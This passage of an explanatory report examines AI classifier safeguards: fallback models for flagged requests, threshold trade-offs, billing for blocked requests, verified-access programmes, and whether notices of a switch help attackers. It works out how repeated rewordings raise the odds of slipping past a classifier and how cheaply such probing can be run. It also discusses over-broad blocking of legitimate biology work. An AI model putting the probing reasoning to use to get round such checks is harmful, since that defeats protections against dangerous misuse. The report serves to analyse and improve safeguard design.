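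Anthropic estimated at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This is not a false positive rate, because it includes correctly flagged requests and counts sessions, which may contain many requests. It also averages over very different users. Because Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at first, a biologist might have run into the fallback far more often than an accountant. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to its tool for office work, warned that phrases merely touching on related topics could trigger a switch.

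For the August 2026 update, Anthropic consulted inside and outside experts and specified in more detail which harmless uses are exempt. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable can now answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. Dual-use requests still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

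A drop in fallbacks can come from raising the threshold or from improving the classifier. Imagine a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous:

| Classifier | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, low threshold | 1 | 300,000 |
| Original, higher threshold | 5 | 45,000 |
| Retrained | 1 | 45,000 |

Either change cuts fallbacks by 85%, but the higher threshold lets through five times as many dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new classifier makes finer distinctions and still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. That is somewhat reassuring, but figures for missed requests before and after the update would better show whether safety suffered.

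### What developers receive and who pays

Developers who build on Claude get more detail than users of Anthropic's own apps. Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026) that a blocked request returns the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. If the developer has set up automatic fallback, the response names the model that answered and lists the tokens each model used. When a classifier interrupts an answer, the fallback model can continue from the unfinished text, so two models may write one answer. In a task with several agents, only the flagged agent changes models.

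A careless developer can still misread these records. After one fallback, later messages in the conversation may go directly to the fallback model without a marker for the switch, so Bricken and colleagues advise checking the usage record for every reply. The developer also has to pass the information on to users, because a company could receive a full record of each switch and show its customers nothing.

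At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it blocked before Fable wrote anything. It now charges for some of them, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says these charges apply in the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

| Event | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Block before any output: biology, distillation or frontier model development | The blocked request |
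| Block before any output: other categories, including cybersecurity | Nothing |
| Block partway through an answer | Input, plus the output already written, at the first model's rates |
| Answer from the fallback model | That model's rates, with a credit because it has no cached copy of the conversation |

The charge does little to deter attackers. At Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, an attacker could send 10,000 test requests of 1,000 tokens each for $80, or 0.8 cents per request. A legitimate user with a 50,000-token conversation could pay up to 40 cents for one false positive, plus the price of the fallback model's answer.

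OpenAI often stops a request instead of switching models. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", and temporary suspensions that customers can appeal. A suspension may cover a whole organisation if the developer has not given each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI says classifiers for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and can then withhold the answer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity. Stopping a request keeps users from mistaking one model's answer for another's, but a false positive can leave them without an answer.

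### Wider access for verified users

Besides its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program, which loosens restrictions for people doing legitimate defensive work. Anthropic says the cyber program covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not yet Opus 5.5. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers "account trust signals", so two people who send the same request may get answers from different models.

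OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. When it started, individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for whole teams. Access now has separate levels. Approval for the first, Daybreak Blue, applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Daybreak Red, which covers specialist models, needs separate approval.

These programmes suit established laboratories and security firms better than students or independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety* that trusted access might not suit everyone. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of using false alarms to lock out existing customers until they verified their identity.

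Verification also does little to resolve the dispute over frontier model development, because a rival AI company that proves its identity only confirms that it is a competitor. It is more useful in biology, where a researcher can show that dangerous-looking work has a medical purpose.

### Whether a notice helps attackers

In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the Hacker News user frb shared a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Attackers can test a visible safeguard, so it needs to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. Anthropic therefore expected the visible safeguard to produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

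A notice helps an attacker by showing which attempts have failed. If each rewording of a dangerous request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Without notices, the attacker would have to judge from the answers which attempts had succeeded.

Hiding the switch to another model helps more when the answers are harder to judge. Someone who asks for a program to break into a computer can run it and see whether it works, so secrecy achieves little. Discovering that an answer about growing a virus is bad might take weeks in a laboratory. By this reasoning, secrecy would be most useful in biology, yet Anthropic made its biology fallback visible from the start. It has other ways to detect repeated testing, such as keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many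 requests.

Hidden changes also damage research. Suppose Fable would solve 90% of a set of tasks and a rival model 85%. If a hidden check sends a fifth of the tasks to a model that solves 60% of them, Fable's measured score falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and the ranking reverses. Secretly weakening Fable itself could have the same effect. Several people who replied to Anthropic's statement raised this problem. One, Soroush Fadaeimanesh, pointed out that testers could now filter their results by which model answered each prompt.

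Similarly, if a hidden check weakens a model's answers in a test of dangerous skills, a safety auditor may underestimate what the model could do for someone who gets past the check. Users also can't report a false positive they don't know about, so the provider learns less about its own mistakes. Anthropic now asks users to report wrongly flagged requests through its apps or an appeal form, and uses the reports to adjust the classifiers.

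On balance, the case for a notice is stronger. A notice gives attackers some extra help, which providers can limit by other means, while secrecy harms every honest user whose request is affected and leaves them unable to respond. The case is stronger still for ChatGPT's switches, because a person in distress is not usually trying to get around a safeguard. If a provider needed secrecy for a particular threat, it could tell users a few weeks later which of their answers had been affected. Attackers would lose the immediate feedback that helps them reword requests efficiently, and researchers could still discard the affected results.
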